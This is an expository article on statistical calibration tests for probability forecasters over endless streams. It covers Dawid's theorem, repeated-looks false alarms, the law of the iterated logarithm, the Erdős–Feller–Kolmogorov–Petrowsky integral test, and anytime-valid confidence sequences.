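# How strict a calibration test can be before an honest forecaster fails it

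## The forecasts, the record and what counts as honest

Probability forecasts are well calibrated when events occur as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibration test compares the forecasts with the outcomes and rejects a forecaster when the two differ too much. Probability forecasts are also common outside meteorology. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) mentions oncologists predicting a patient's survival without progression of the disease and banks predicting loan defaults.

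A single outcome can't settle whether a probability was right. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was in error if it then rained. The natural reply is to look at many forecasts together, but chance affects long records too. Even when a forecaster gives the exact probability of every event, the outcomes will usually differ somewhat from the forecasts, just as 100 flips of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. A test therefore needs a tolerance, the largest gap between forecasts and outcomes that it accepts. A smaller tolerance catches more bad forecasters but also fails more good ones through bad luck. If the forecasts never end, a good forecaster has unlimited chances to be unlucky, and it is not obvious that any useful tolerance is safe.

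### The stream and the record

Number the events t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before each one the forecaster announces a probability p_t that it will happen. The outcome y_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two running totals describe the record after n forecasts:

S_n = (y_1 − p_1) + (y_2 − p_2) + … + (y_n − p_n)

V_n = p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_n(1 − p_n)

S_n is the cumulative error, which is positive when events have happened more often than the forecasts implied. V_n is the accumulated variance, which measures how much chance variation a good record should show. A forecast of 50% adds 0.25 to V_n, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0099, and a forecast of 0% or 100% adds nothing.

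From here on, an honest forecaster is one whose p_t equals the true probability of the next event given everything known before it. Neither sincerity nor calibration is enough to meet this definition. Someone can sincerely believe that a biased coin is fair. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day is calibrated, though such forecasts carry no information about which days will be wet.

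Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, picture an honest record as one in which the forecaster announces p_t and Nature then draws the outcome with exactly that probability. The record is honest whatever method the forecaster uses to choose the numbers.

If the forecaster is honest, the event happens with probability p_n, and the running total S_n rises by 1 − p_n. With probability 1 − p_n the event does not happen, and S_n falls by p_n. The average change is p_n(1 − p_n) − (1 − p_n)p_n = 0, so S_n is a martingale, a running total whose expected next value equals its present value. The average squared change is p_n(1 − p_n), which is also the amount the forecast adds to V_n. Since each new error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, the products of different errors also average zero, and the expected square of S_n equals the expected value of V_n. The typical size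 of an honest forecaster's cumulative error is therefore about the square root of V_n.

This argument doesn't require the events to be independent, provided the forecaster takes the past into account at every step. Dawid and Vovk consider a coin whose chance of heads is a hidden number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The flips depend on one another, because every head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Before the first flip, the chance of heads on any later flip is 50%. After r heads in n flips, the honest forecast for the next flip is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. If the hidden number is 0.8, the share of heads settles at 80%, the honest forecasts approach the same value, and their average error goes to zero. If a forecaster kept to 50% instead, the average error would settle at 30 percentage points.

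The argument requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is made. If a forecaster announces on Friday the chances of rain for both Saturday and Sunday, and the same weather front determines both outcomes, the two errors will tend to share a sign and V_n will understate the drift. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) addresses this problem, which invalidates the simplest sequential tests when forecasts are made more than one step ahead. Repeated forecasts of a single event, such as daily updates on one election, also need separate treatment, because the argument here assumes that each forecast is for a new event. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a test for such repeated forecasts.

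### What Dawid proved, and what he left open

A forecaster is coherent if all their probabilities come from a single joint distribution over everything that might be observed. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

The theorem also applies to parts of the record. A tester can select forecasts by any rule that uses only what was known before each outcome, such as taking all the days with a forecast near 30% or all the days that follow a wet one. If the rule selects infinitely many days, then with probability one the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinks to zero. The restriction matters because a tester who saw the outcomes first could select only dry days, which would make the frequency zero.

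The proof for the whole stream divides each error by its position in the list and adds up the results. This sum, of (y_t − p_t)/t, is again a martingale, and its expected square never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale with a bounded expected square converges to a finite limit with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a standard fact about series, then implies that S_n/n goes to zero.

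"With probability one" refers to the forecaster's own distribution. Dawid doubted that a "true" probability of rain on a given day means anything, while Lai and colleagues distinguish the forecaster's distribution from the one that generates the events. If the forecaster is honest, the two give the same probabilities and the theorem describes what will happen. Otherwise it describes only what the forecaster is committed to believing. Dawid imagined a forecaster who gives a median for each day's maximum temperature and finds, over many days, that 80% of the temperatures were above it. To be coherent, this forecaster must still put the chance of lasting miscalibration at zero, which Dawid counted against the theory of coherence. The theorem has held up well, and *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) extends it to forecasters who announce intervals instead of single probabilities.

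A tester needs to know how fast an honest forecaster's average error should shrink, and the theorem does not provide that. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, observed that "no finite initial sequence constrains a limit in any way". A forecaster could be wrong by 30 points on each of the first million events, forecast honestly after that, and still have an average error that goes to zero.

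Dawid's appendix shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−a) for every a below ½. More generally, S_n becomes negligible relative to any growing function g(n) for which the sum of 1/g(n)² is finite, such as √n · ln n. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, that function equals about 921 heads, while the typical drift is 50. A tolerance set by this function would eventually be safe for an honest forecaster, but the theorem doesn't specify when, and the test would be very lax in the meantime.

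### A test at one fixed moment

For a single check at a planned time there is a much sharper answer. Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid published a test in 1993 that divides the cumulative error by its typical size:

Z = S_n / √V_n

If the outcomes come from the same joint distribution as the forecasts, Z is approximately standard normal once V_n is large, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A tester willing to accept a 5% risk of rejecting an honest forecaster therefore rejects when Z falls outside that range.

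The numerical examples from here on use a forecaster who says 50% before every flip of a fair coin and a tester who allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 10,000 flips, V_n is 2,500 and its square root is 50, so the band is ±1.96 × 50, or ±98 heads. The forecaster passes with 4,902 to 5,098 heads, which is within 0.98 percentage points of 50%.

| Flips | V_n | 95% band in heads | 95% band in percentage points |
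|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | ±98 | ±0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | ±980 | ±0.098 |

The allowance in heads grows with the square root of the number of flips, while the allowance in percentage points shrinks at the same rate, so halving the band in percentage points takes four times as many flips. After 10,000 flips the band is 0.98 points, but the test often misses an error of that size. If the coin really lands heads 51% of the time, the expected excess is 100 heads, just past the 98 that the band allows, so a forecaster who says 50% still passes about half the time.

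The width of the band depends on V_n, not just on the number of forecasts. If the forecaster says 1% on each of 10,000 occasions, V_n is only 99, and the band is about ±19.5 events around an expected 100. A tester who used the coin's ±98 here would accept as many as 198 events, almost double the expected number.

Honest forecasts can depend on earlier outcomes, so V_n after a given number of events is often unpredictable. The version in Dawid and Vovk therefore fixes the variance instead of the number of events. The tester chooses a large number B, waits until V_n reaches it, and compares S_n/√B with the normal distribution. The normal approximation then holds for every joint distribution under which V_n grows without limit, so the tester need not know how the forecaster made the forecasts. The test also works on part of the record if the tester selects that part without seeing the outcomes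 of the forecasts in it.

All of this assumes that the tester checks the record only once. A tester who runs the same test at 100, at 10,000 and at 1,000,000 flips has three nearly independent chances of a false alarm, and the overall risk is about 14%. The risk keeps rising with further tests, and the law of the iterated logarithm explains why a false alarm is certain if the flips and tests continue forever.

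### Three meanings of "passes"

"The honest forecaster passes" can mean at least three things when the stream is endless, and writers on the subject do not all use the same meaning.

The strictest guarantee for practical purposes is that, with probability at least 1 − α, an honest forecaster never fails. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) defines this through the set of infinite outcome sequences that a test accepts. That set must have probability at least 1 − ε under whatever process generates the data, where ε corresponds to α. With α set at 5%, a tester who followed 1,000 honest forecasters forever would expect to reject at most 50. This guarantee is suitable when a rejection has consequences, such as dismissing the forecaster or switching off a system.

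A weaker guarantee is that an honest forecaster almost surely fails only finitely many times. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, uses this standard for procedures that may change their verdict as data arrive, requiring that they make only finitely many mistakes. Leshem's example, due to Cover, is a shrinking interval around the average of independent observations that contains the true mean at all but finitely many times. However, a tester can't tell which false alarm will be the last, and a test could meet this standard while failing an honest forecaster at every look up to the billionth event.

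For a fair coin, a tester can turn the weaker guarantee into the stricter one. If failures almost surely stop, the chance of any failure after flip N falls towards zero as N grows. The tester can therefore pick an N for which that chance is below 5% and ignore every failure up to that flip. The drawback is that the test can't catch a bad forecaster until after flip N.

Another test requires only that the record almost surely stay within some constant multiple of the tolerance. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of condition to define when the truth values of mathematical statements look like flips of a biased coin. The observed frequency among the first m selected statements must stay within c√(log log m)/√m of the coin's probability, with a further allowance for complicated selection rules. A truly random sequence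 almost surely satisfies this for some c, but that c depends on how the sequence turns out, because it has to be large enough to cover early bad luck. No finite record can violate the condition, since a larger c can always accommodate it, so the condition describes infinite sequences well but can't flag a miscalibrated forecaster. It can if the tester fixes c in advance, but then an honest forecaster may also fail.

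If a record exceeds a positive tolerance only finitely often, it also stays within some constant multiple of that tolerance, because the largest ratio of record to tolerance among those exceptions can serve as the constant. The converse is false, since a record can exceed a tolerance infinitely often without ever exceeding twice that tolerance. A claim that honest forecasters stay within a tolerance "up to a constant" therefore does not justify testing them against the tolerance itself.

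### Why the risk is never zero

No test that can reject the coin forecaster after finitely many flips can have an α of zero. Suppose the test rejects after some particular run of n flips. A fair coin produces that run with probability 2^(−n), so the risk of a false alarm is at least that large. Even 10,000 heads in a row have a positive probability, roughly 10^(−3010), under honest forecasts of 50%. The same holds for any forecaster who never says 0% or 100%. If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, or fails to happen after a forecast of 100%, the test can reject the forecaster with no risk of a false alarm.

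*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) uses the fair coin as a standard example of a falsifiable hypothesis, even though every sample is logically consistent with it. For every α above zero, there is a test that wrongly rejects the hypothesis with probability at most α at each sample size and, if the coin is not fair, rejects it with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. Olszewski and Sandroni show that any test that judges only the complete infinite record, such as a check on whether S_n/n goes to zero, can be replaced by one that always rejects after finitely many outcomes. The new test rejects everything the original did, and its extra risk of a false alarm can be as small as the tester likes. In general, the smaller that risk, the longer a bad forecaster takes to fail.

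A small probability is not enough to justify a rejection. Every sequence of 10,000 flips is as improbable as 10,000 heads, and one of them has to occur. Glenn Shafer raised this problem in *ERCIM News* in 2026 for Cournot's principle, the maxim that an event of very small probability will not happen. His answer is that the tester must commit to a way of betting against the forecaster before seeing the outcomes. The band of ±98 heads meets this requirement if the tester chooses both the band and the number of flips in advance.

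## How far an honest record strays over an endless stream

A band of ±1.96 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is √V_n, gives the coin forecaster a 5% risk of failing a single planned test. If the tester keeps applying the same band as the flips accumulate, the forecaster is certain to fail eventually.

Suppose the tester looks only after 100 flips, 10,000 flips, 1,000,000 flips and so on, multiplying by 100 each time. At each look, 99% of the flips are new. By the normal approximation, the new flips leave the total outside the band with a probability of at least 4.8%, whatever the old flips added up to. The probability is lowest when the old heads and tails balance exactly. The chance of passing k looks in a row is therefore at most about 0.95^k, which goes to zero as k grows, and extra looks in between can only lower it. The 4.8% minimum also applies after a failure, so the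 failures never stop, and the fixed band doesn't meet even the weaker guarantee that an honest forecaster fails only finitely many times.

The same argument works for any fixed number of standard deviations. A band of five standard deviations also eventually fails every honest forecaster, although this would almost certainly take longer than any real stream lasts.

Even at 1.96, the average wait for the first false alarm is infinite, although the alarm is certain to come. Let T be the flip at which it occurs. If T had a finite average, the expected value of S_T² would equal that of V_T, as it does after a fixed number of flips. But an alarm requires S_T² to be more than 3.84 (1.96²) times V_T, so the average can't be finite. If the tester looks after every flip, the chance that the record has stayed inside the band for all n flips falls roughly as n^(−0.13) when n is large. The number of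 flips has to grow about 190-fold to halve that chance.

### Repeated looks at the same record

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the risk of a false positive from repeated testing in 1969, for medical trials and similar studies in which researchers test their data as they come in. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce their figures for normally distributed data that arrive in equal batches. After each batch, the researcher tests all the data collected so far at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result. The last column of the table gives the risk if each test used only the newest batch.

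| Number of looks | False-alarm risk, whole record tested each time | False-alarm risk, new data only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The risk rises more slowly for the whole record because successive looks share most of their data. The standardised errors S_n/√V_n after m and n flips have a correlation of √(m/n). For 10,000 and 10,100 flips it is 0.995, so the later look almost repeats the earlier one. For 100 and 10,000 flips it is 0.1. The risk therefore depends mainly on the factor by which the record has grown, and looking more often within a given stretch adds comparatively little.

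A tester who runs a fresh 5% test on each day's forecasts gets no such protection. The probability that an honest forecaster gets through a year without an alarm is 0.95^365, or about 1 in 135 million. The tester should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and more than half of honest forecasters will have one within 14 days. If the tester instead applied the band to the whole record once a day, the risk of a false alarm over the year would be a little under one half.

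Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated testing a fair coin after every flip. In 10,000 runs per setting, the coin failed a 5% test within 50 flips about 17% of the time, within 100 about 23%, and within 150 about 26%. These risks are lower than a table for normal data would suggest because the number of heads must be a whole number, which usually puts the true level of each test below 5%. The test cannot reject at all in the first five flips, since even five heads in a row are not rare enough.

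The same problem arises beyond coins. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, simulated hundreds of experiments that estimated a treatment's effect. They tracked the share of experiments in which an ordinary 90% confidence interval had missed the true effect at least once so far. That share started at 10% and grew quickly.

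If the number of looks is fixed in advance, a stricter threshold at each look solves the problem. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% risk to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. For the coin forecaster, the band widens from 1.96 to about 2.55 standard deviations. McPherson also stressed that researchers should write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol. An endless stream has no last look, so no single threshold can keep the overall risk at 5%.

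The certainty of failure matters most if the tester wants the forecaster to fail. The statistician I. J. Good often pointed out that a researcher who may stop at will can be sure of rejecting a true hypothesis, "provided that he is prepared to go on sampling for a long time". Deborah Mayo recalls the remark in Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) and replies that the cheating lies in reporting the significance level of the final test as if the sample size had been fixed. A tester who watches a forecaster for years and publishes the record on the day it crosses 1.96 standard deviations does the same. Such stopping is common. In a survey that Sanborn and Hills cite, 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant.

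### The law of the iterated logarithm

Since any fixed band fails, the tolerance has to grow faster than √V_n. Dawid showed in his appendix that √n · ln n is more than enough. The law of the iterated logarithm (LIL) gives the rate at which honest records actually stray. Khinchin proved the original version in 1924, and Kolmogorov proved a more general one for independent variables in 1929. Stout's *A martingale analogue of Kolmogorov's law of the iterated logarithm* (1970) extended it to martingales, the version needed for an honest forecaster's cumulative error.

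The law compares S_n with the envelope

√(2 V_n ln ln V_n)

If V_n grows without limit, then almost surely S_n exceeds 0.99 times this envelope infinitely often but exceeds 1.01 times it only finitely often. The same holds for any other factors below and above 1, and for errors in the negative direction. An honest record therefore keeps returning close to the envelope on both sides.

Martingale versions of the law differ in how they measure variation. Hall and Heyde (1976), in *On a unified approach to the law of the iterated logarithm*, contrast versions that use a fixed sequence of variances with versions that add up the variance of each step given the past, as V_n does. V_n suits a tester, who can compute it from the announced forecasts without knowing what the forecaster would have said had earlier outcomes been different.

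Hall and Heyde's proof represents the martingale as Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, observed at random times. Those times are hard to compute, but under suitable conditions V_n approximates them closely enough that the LIL carries over from Brownian motion to the martingale. The main condition in Stout's version is that each step be small compared with √(V_n / ln ln V_n). A forecast error is never larger than 1, so this holds once V_n is large. The only remaining requirement is that V_n grow without limit.

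That requirement can fail if the forecasts approach 0% or 100% quickly. Suppose the honest forecasts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. V_n then never exceeds 2/3, which is less chance variation than in three fair coin flips. The expected number of events in the infinite stream is one, and with probability 29% none ever happens. In such cases S_n almost surely converges to a finite value, and the LIL doesn't apply. A tolerance that depends on V_n also stops growing, and a tester learns almost nothing from further forecasts.

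V_n can also grow without limit but very slowly. If daily measurements are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties, the chance that day t sets a new record high is 1/t. An honest forecaster would expect about 14.4 record highs in the first million days, and V_n would be only about 12.7. The LIL holds for this stream, but after a million forecasts the envelope extends only about 4.9 events on each side.

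### Why the logarithm is taken twice

One logarithm comes from the number of separate chances for an honest record to stray, and the other from the shape of the normal curve. To count these chances, we can mark the moments when V_n reaches r, r², r³ and so on, for some number r greater than 1. At the k-th mark, ln V_n is about k ln r, so the number of marks passed is proportional to ln V_n. Marks that are far apart give nearly independent chances of an unusual error.

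At each mark S_n/√V_n is roughly normal, and the probability that it exceeds x is roughly e^(−x²/2), apart from a factor of 1/x that can be ignored for now. Let the tolerance be c times the LIL envelope, so that x = c√(2 ln ln V_n). Then

e^(−x²/2) = (ln V_n)^(−c²)

which is proportional to k^(−c²). What happens in the long run depends on whether the sum of these probabilities over all k is finite. It is finite if c is above 1 and infinite if c is below 1.

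If c is above 1, the probabilities that the running total is beyond the tolerance at each mark have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, this almost surely happens at only finitely many marks. The chance that the total crosses a given level at some point in a stretch between marks is at most about twice the chance that it ends the stretch beyond that level. With r close to 1, the tolerance barely changes within a stretch, so the total almost surely crosses it in only finitely many stretches too.

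If c is below 1, the proof uses the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, by which infinitely many of a sequence of independent events almost surely happen if their probabilities have an infinite sum. The proof applies the lemma to the changes in S_n from one mark to the next, because the cumulative errors themselves share their early flips and so are not independent. For a fair coin the changes are independent, and if r is large, each accounts for nearly all the variance at the later mark. The earlier total is too small by comparison to cancel the change, so there are infinitely many crossings. When honest forecasts depend on earlier outcomes, the changes need not be independent, and the Brownian representation in Hall and Heyde replaces this step.

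### The exact boundary

The LIL doesn't settle what happens to a tolerance whose ratio to the envelope approaches 1. A sharper theorem, named after Erdős, Feller, Kolmogorov and Petrowsky, covers that case. According to *A game-theoretic proof of Erdős-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm* (Sasai, Miyabe and Takemura, 2014), Kolmogorov seems to have found it first, but Lévy's book stated it without a proof. Erdős gave a complete proof for coin flips, Feller generalised it and Petrowsky proved the version for Brownian motion.

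Let the tolerance be ψ standard deviations, where ψ may grow with the accumulated variance λ but never falls. The theorem turns on the integral

∫ ψ(λ) e^(−ψ(λ)²/2) dλ/λ

taken from 1 to infinity. If the integral is finite, S_n almost surely exceeds ψ standard deviations only finitely often. If it is infinite, S_n almost surely does so infinitely often. No tolerance of this kind gives a probability in between.

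The integral adds up the chances of a crossing. Because dλ/λ is a small change in ln λ, each doubling of the record's length counts as the same amount of time, in line with the repeated-looks figures. At any one moment, the chance of exceeding ψ standard deviations is roughly e^(−ψ²/2)/ψ. The higher the tolerance, the more briefly a record stays above it, so each unit of ln λ contains about ψ² separate opportunities to cross. Multiplying the two gives the integrand.

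With ψ fixed at 1.96, the integrand is a constant divided by λ, so the integral is infinite, which agrees with the argument about the fixed band. The integral is also infinite for the LIL envelope, where ψ² = 2 ln ln λ. A tester who uses exactly that envelope as the tolerance will therefore fail every honest forecaster infinitely often, provided V_n keeps growing.

To find out how much must be added, take

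ψ² = 2 ln ln λ + a ln ln ln λ

and write w for ln ln λ. Then e^(−ψ²/2) equals e^(−w) · w^(−a/2), while dλ/λ equals e^w dw. The exponentials cancel. For large w the remaining factor ψ is close to √(2w), so the integrand becomes, up to a constant,

w^((1 − a)/2) dw

The integral is finite only if a is greater than 3. At a = 3 the integrand is 1/w, and its integral, ln w = ln ln ln λ, grows without limit, but extremely slowly. An honest forecaster therefore exceeds the tolerance infinitely often if a is 3 or less, but only finitely often if a is even slightly larger, such as 3.01.

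The critical value of a assumes that the tester checks constantly. If the tester checks only when V_n doubles, an honest forecaster has one chance to fail per doubling instead of about ψ², and the sum of the failure probabilities is finite whenever a is greater than 1. Checking less often therefore makes a stricter tolerance safe, but it changes only the smaller term and leaves the leading term, 2 ln ln λ, the same.

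There is no strictest safe tolerance. When a = 3, which is just too strict, adding b ln ln ln ln λ to ψ² makes the integral finite for any b above 2. At b = 2 the integral is infinite again, and adding a term with one more logarithm can make it finite. In general, if a series of positive terms has a finite sum, its terms can be multiplied by some sequence that grows to infinity slowly enough to keep the sum finite. The same holds for the integral, so a tester can always tighten a safe tolerance slightly and keep it safe.

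### Proving it with bets

Sasai and colleagues proved the theorem for coin flips by constructing betting strategies. Their paper *Erdős-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm for self-normalized martingales* (2015) extends the proof to martingales in general. "Self-normalized" means that the sum of squared errors, A_n² = (y_1 − p_1)² + … + (y_n − p_n)², replaces the accumulated variance. For forecasts of 50% the two are identical, because every squared error is 0.25. For other forecasts with bounded errors, the long-run difference is too small to change which tolerances are safe.

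A bettor starts with some money and, before each outcome, chooses a stake M. The bet pays M(y_t − p_t). The bettor must never go into debt. If the forecaster is honest, every bet is fair and the bettor's wealth is a non-negative martingale, which almost surely stays bounded. To prove that a pattern of outcomes has probability zero, it is enough to find a strategy that makes the bettor's wealth unbounded whenever the pattern occurs.

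The building block is a bettor who always stakes the same proportion γ of current wealth. After n outcomes this multiplies the initial wealth by approximately

exp(γS_n − γ²A_n²/2)

If S_n has reached ψA_n, the best choice in hindsight is γ = ψ/A_n, which multiplies the money by e^(ψ²/2). Since the bettor doesn't know in advance when a crossing will come, the strategy divides the money among infinitely many accounts. Account k stakes the proportion ψ(k)/√k, which is right for a crossing at A_n² = k, and its share of the initial money is proportional to

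a_k · (ψ(k)/k) · e^(−ψ(k)²/2)

where a_k grows slowly to infinity. The shares have to add up to a finite amount, and a suitable a_k exists exactly when the integral is finite.

Suppose a crossing occurs when A_n² is v. About v/ψ(v) accounts, those with k just below v, have stakes close enough to the ideal one to grow by a factor of e^(ψ²/2), up to a constant. This growth cancels the small exponential in their shares, so each account is worth about a_k · ψ(v)/v and together they are worth about a_k. Later crossings involve larger values of a_k, so infinitely many crossings would make the bettor's wealth unbounded, which has probability zero if the forecaster is honest.

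If the integral is infinite, the bettor has to profit when crossings stop. The strategy divides the stream into cycles that begin when A_n² reaches k^(5k), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the record stays within the tolerance throughout cycle k, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of at least

1 + C · ln k · ψ e^(−ψ²/2)

for some constant C, with ψ evaluated at the start of the next cycle. The product of these factors is infinite because the integral is. If the record crosses the tolerance, the bettor still has at least half of the wealth with which the cycle began, and waits for the record to come back before resuming. A record that from some point on never crosses therefore also makes the bettor's wealth unbounded, so straying too little counts against a claim of honesty as well.

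The 2015 theorem requires A_n to grow without limit and the possible size of each error to be at most of order A_n/ψ³. Hall and Heyde had noted that the integral test needs slightly stricter conditions than the LIL, even for independent variables. Forecast errors never exceed 1, so the stricter condition places no further restriction on a calibration test.

### The envelope for a fair coin

For the coin forecaster, V_n is n/4, so one standard deviation is √n/2 heads. The last column of the table uses a = 4, a round number above the critical value of 3. Sasai and colleagues also use 4.

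| Flips | LIL envelope in standard deviations | LIL envelope in heads | LIL envelope in percentage points | Chance of being outside the envelope at that flip | Boundary with a = 4, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.53 | ±7.6 | ±7.6 | 13% | ±8.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | ±101 | ±1.01 | 4% | ±1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | ±1,123 | ±0.11 | 2.5% | ±0.15 |

The formula is undefined for the first four flips, when V_n is at most 1, and ln ln V_n is negative from the fifth flip through the tenth. From the eleventh flip until about the 3,700th, the envelope is narrower than the fixed band of 1.96 standard deviations, which makes it the harsher test. The envelope widens very slowly relative to √V_n and doesn't reach three standard deviations until about 5 × 10^39 flips.

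Like Dawid's theorem, the LIL doesn't constrain any finite part of the record. An honest forecaster can be outside the envelope at any particular flip, with the probability given in the table, or for a long run of flips.

The law of the iterated logarithm justifies the form of the condition in Garrabrant and colleagues, which allows an error of c√(log log m)/√m. For a fair coin and any c above √½ (about 0.71), the error stays within this bound from some point on, with probability 1.

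The boundary with a = 4 guarantees only that an honest forecaster almost surely stops failing eventually. The integral from the 10,000th flip onwards suggests that an honest forecaster has about a 20% chance of crossing the boundary by the trillionth flip and about a 60% chance of ever crossing it. Both figures are far above a 5% budget. Starting late enough would bring the risk below 5%, but the integral's convergence alone doesn't determine how late. To work that out, the tester needs a bound on the probability of any crossing, which requires inequalities that hold at every finite n.

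## Setting a tolerance that holds at every moment

A tester who accepts a 5% risk of failing an honest forecaster needs a band that the forecaster's record has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving, however long the stream of forecasts runs. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins published bands of this kind in 1967 under the name "confidence sequences", and Robbins developed the method in a 1970 article. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea to them in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) and give the formulas that much later work uses.

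A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every outcome, and with probability at least 95% all the intervals contain their targets. In a calibration test, the target after n forecasts is the average true probability of the first n events, and the interval is centered on the observed frequency. If the forecaster is honest, the average forecast equals the target. The tester therefore rejects the forecaster as soon as the average forecast falls outside the interval, which happens when S_n leaves the corresponding band around zero.

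The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds whenever the tester checks the record and whatever rule the tester uses to stop. Howard and colleagues prove that a 95% chance of being right at all times is equivalent to a 95% chance of being right at a single time, however the tester picks that time. The tester may even pick it in hindsight, choosing the moment when the record looked worst.

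### One bet size gives a straight line

The construction starts with a number λ above zero. After each outcome, the tester multiplies a running product by

exp(λ(y_t − p_t) − λ²/8)

For a fair coin the error y_t − p_t is +½ or −½ with equal probability, so the average of exp(λ(y_t − p_t)) is (e^(λ/2) + e^(−λ/2))/2. A term-by-term comparison of the power series shows that this average never exceeds e^(λ²/8). By a lemma that Hoeffding published in 1963, the same limit applies to honest forecasts of any probability. Each new factor therefore has an expected value of at most 1, and the product after n outcomes,

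L_n = exp(λS_n − λ²n/8)

is a supermartingale, a running quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. It resembles the wealth of the bettor who always stakes the same proportion, so λ can be thought of as the size of the bet.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that L_n ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the tester freezes the product the first time it reaches 1/α. The frozen product is still a supermartingale that starts at 1, so its expected value at any later time is at most 1. If it has reached 1/α by then, it is worth at least 1/α. If the chance of that were greater than α, those cases alone would push the expected value above 1. The bound of α therefore holds for every horizon, so it also holds with no time limit.

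Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about the record. With probability at least 1 − α, the cumulative error stays below

ln(1/α)/λ + λn/8

at every n. This boundary is a straight line. For a two-sided band, the tester draws a line on each side and gives each one half of α.

The best λ depends on the flip at which the tester wants the band to be narrow. For the coin forecaster at 10,000 flips, it is about 0.054, which gives a band of ±136 heads at that flip, or 2.7 standard deviations. The fixed-time band of ±98 heads is narrower, partly because it relies on the normal approximation. A fixed-time band from the same exponential inequality would also be ±136 heads, so making the band valid at all other flips doesn't widen it at the chosen one.

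The line is too loose for short and long streams. At 100 flips it allows an error of 69 heads, although the largest possible error is 50. However long the stream gets, the allowance never falls below λ/8, or 0.68 percentage points, so a forecaster who is always wrong by half a point will probably never fail.

### Averaging over bet sizes

Robbins's remedy was to use all bet sizes at once. An average of supermartingales that start at 1 is another supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the average too. If the weights on λ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, the average has a simple form. Write v for n/4, which is V_n in the case of the coin. Then λ²n/8 equals λ²v/2, and the average works out as

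√(ρ/(v + ρ)) · exp(S_n²/(2(v + ρ)))

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for S_n gives the boundary:

±√((v + ρ) · ln((v + ρ)/(α²ρ)))

Because the normal distribution includes negative values of λ, the formula covers errors in both directions without splitting α.

The tuning parameter ρ determines where the band is tightest relative to √v. At α = 5%, this is where v is about 8.2 times ρ, so with ρ = 300 the band is tightest near v = 2,460, or about 9,850 flips. At 10,000 flips (v = 2,500), the band is √(2,800 × ln(3,733)), or ±152 heads. This is ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±0.98 for a single planned look.

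If ρ is chosen so that the band is tightest too early, the band is only slightly wider than it needs to be later on. Howard and colleagues calculate that it is about 3.0 standard deviations at its tightest and 3.6 when the record is 100 times longer. The band widens more when ρ is set for too late a time. With ρ = 300, the band after 100 flips is so wide that the coin forecaster fails only with at least 95 heads or at least 95 tails.

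The normal mixture's tolerance, unlike the straight line's, shrinks towards zero in percentage points, so the test eventually detects any constant error. The tolerance for the cumulative error grows like √(v ln v), somewhat faster than the √(v ln ln v) of the law of the iterated logarithm. This is because the bet sizes that profit from an error at time v lie in a range about 1/√v wide. A normal distribution gives that range a weight proportional to 1/√v, and the cumulative error has to be large enough to make up for that small weight. Any smooth set of weights that is positive around zero gives the same growth rate. To reach the iterated-logarithm rate, the tester has to put much more weight on very small bets.

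### Stitching lines together

The other method also goes back to Darling and Robbins. The tester divides the stream into epochs, each longer than the one before by a fixed factor, and draws a separate straight line for each. The tester gives each epoch a share of α, and the shares sum to 1, so the risks of crossing the lines add up to at most α. Because there are infinitely many epochs, the shares have to shrink, but they can shrink slowly.

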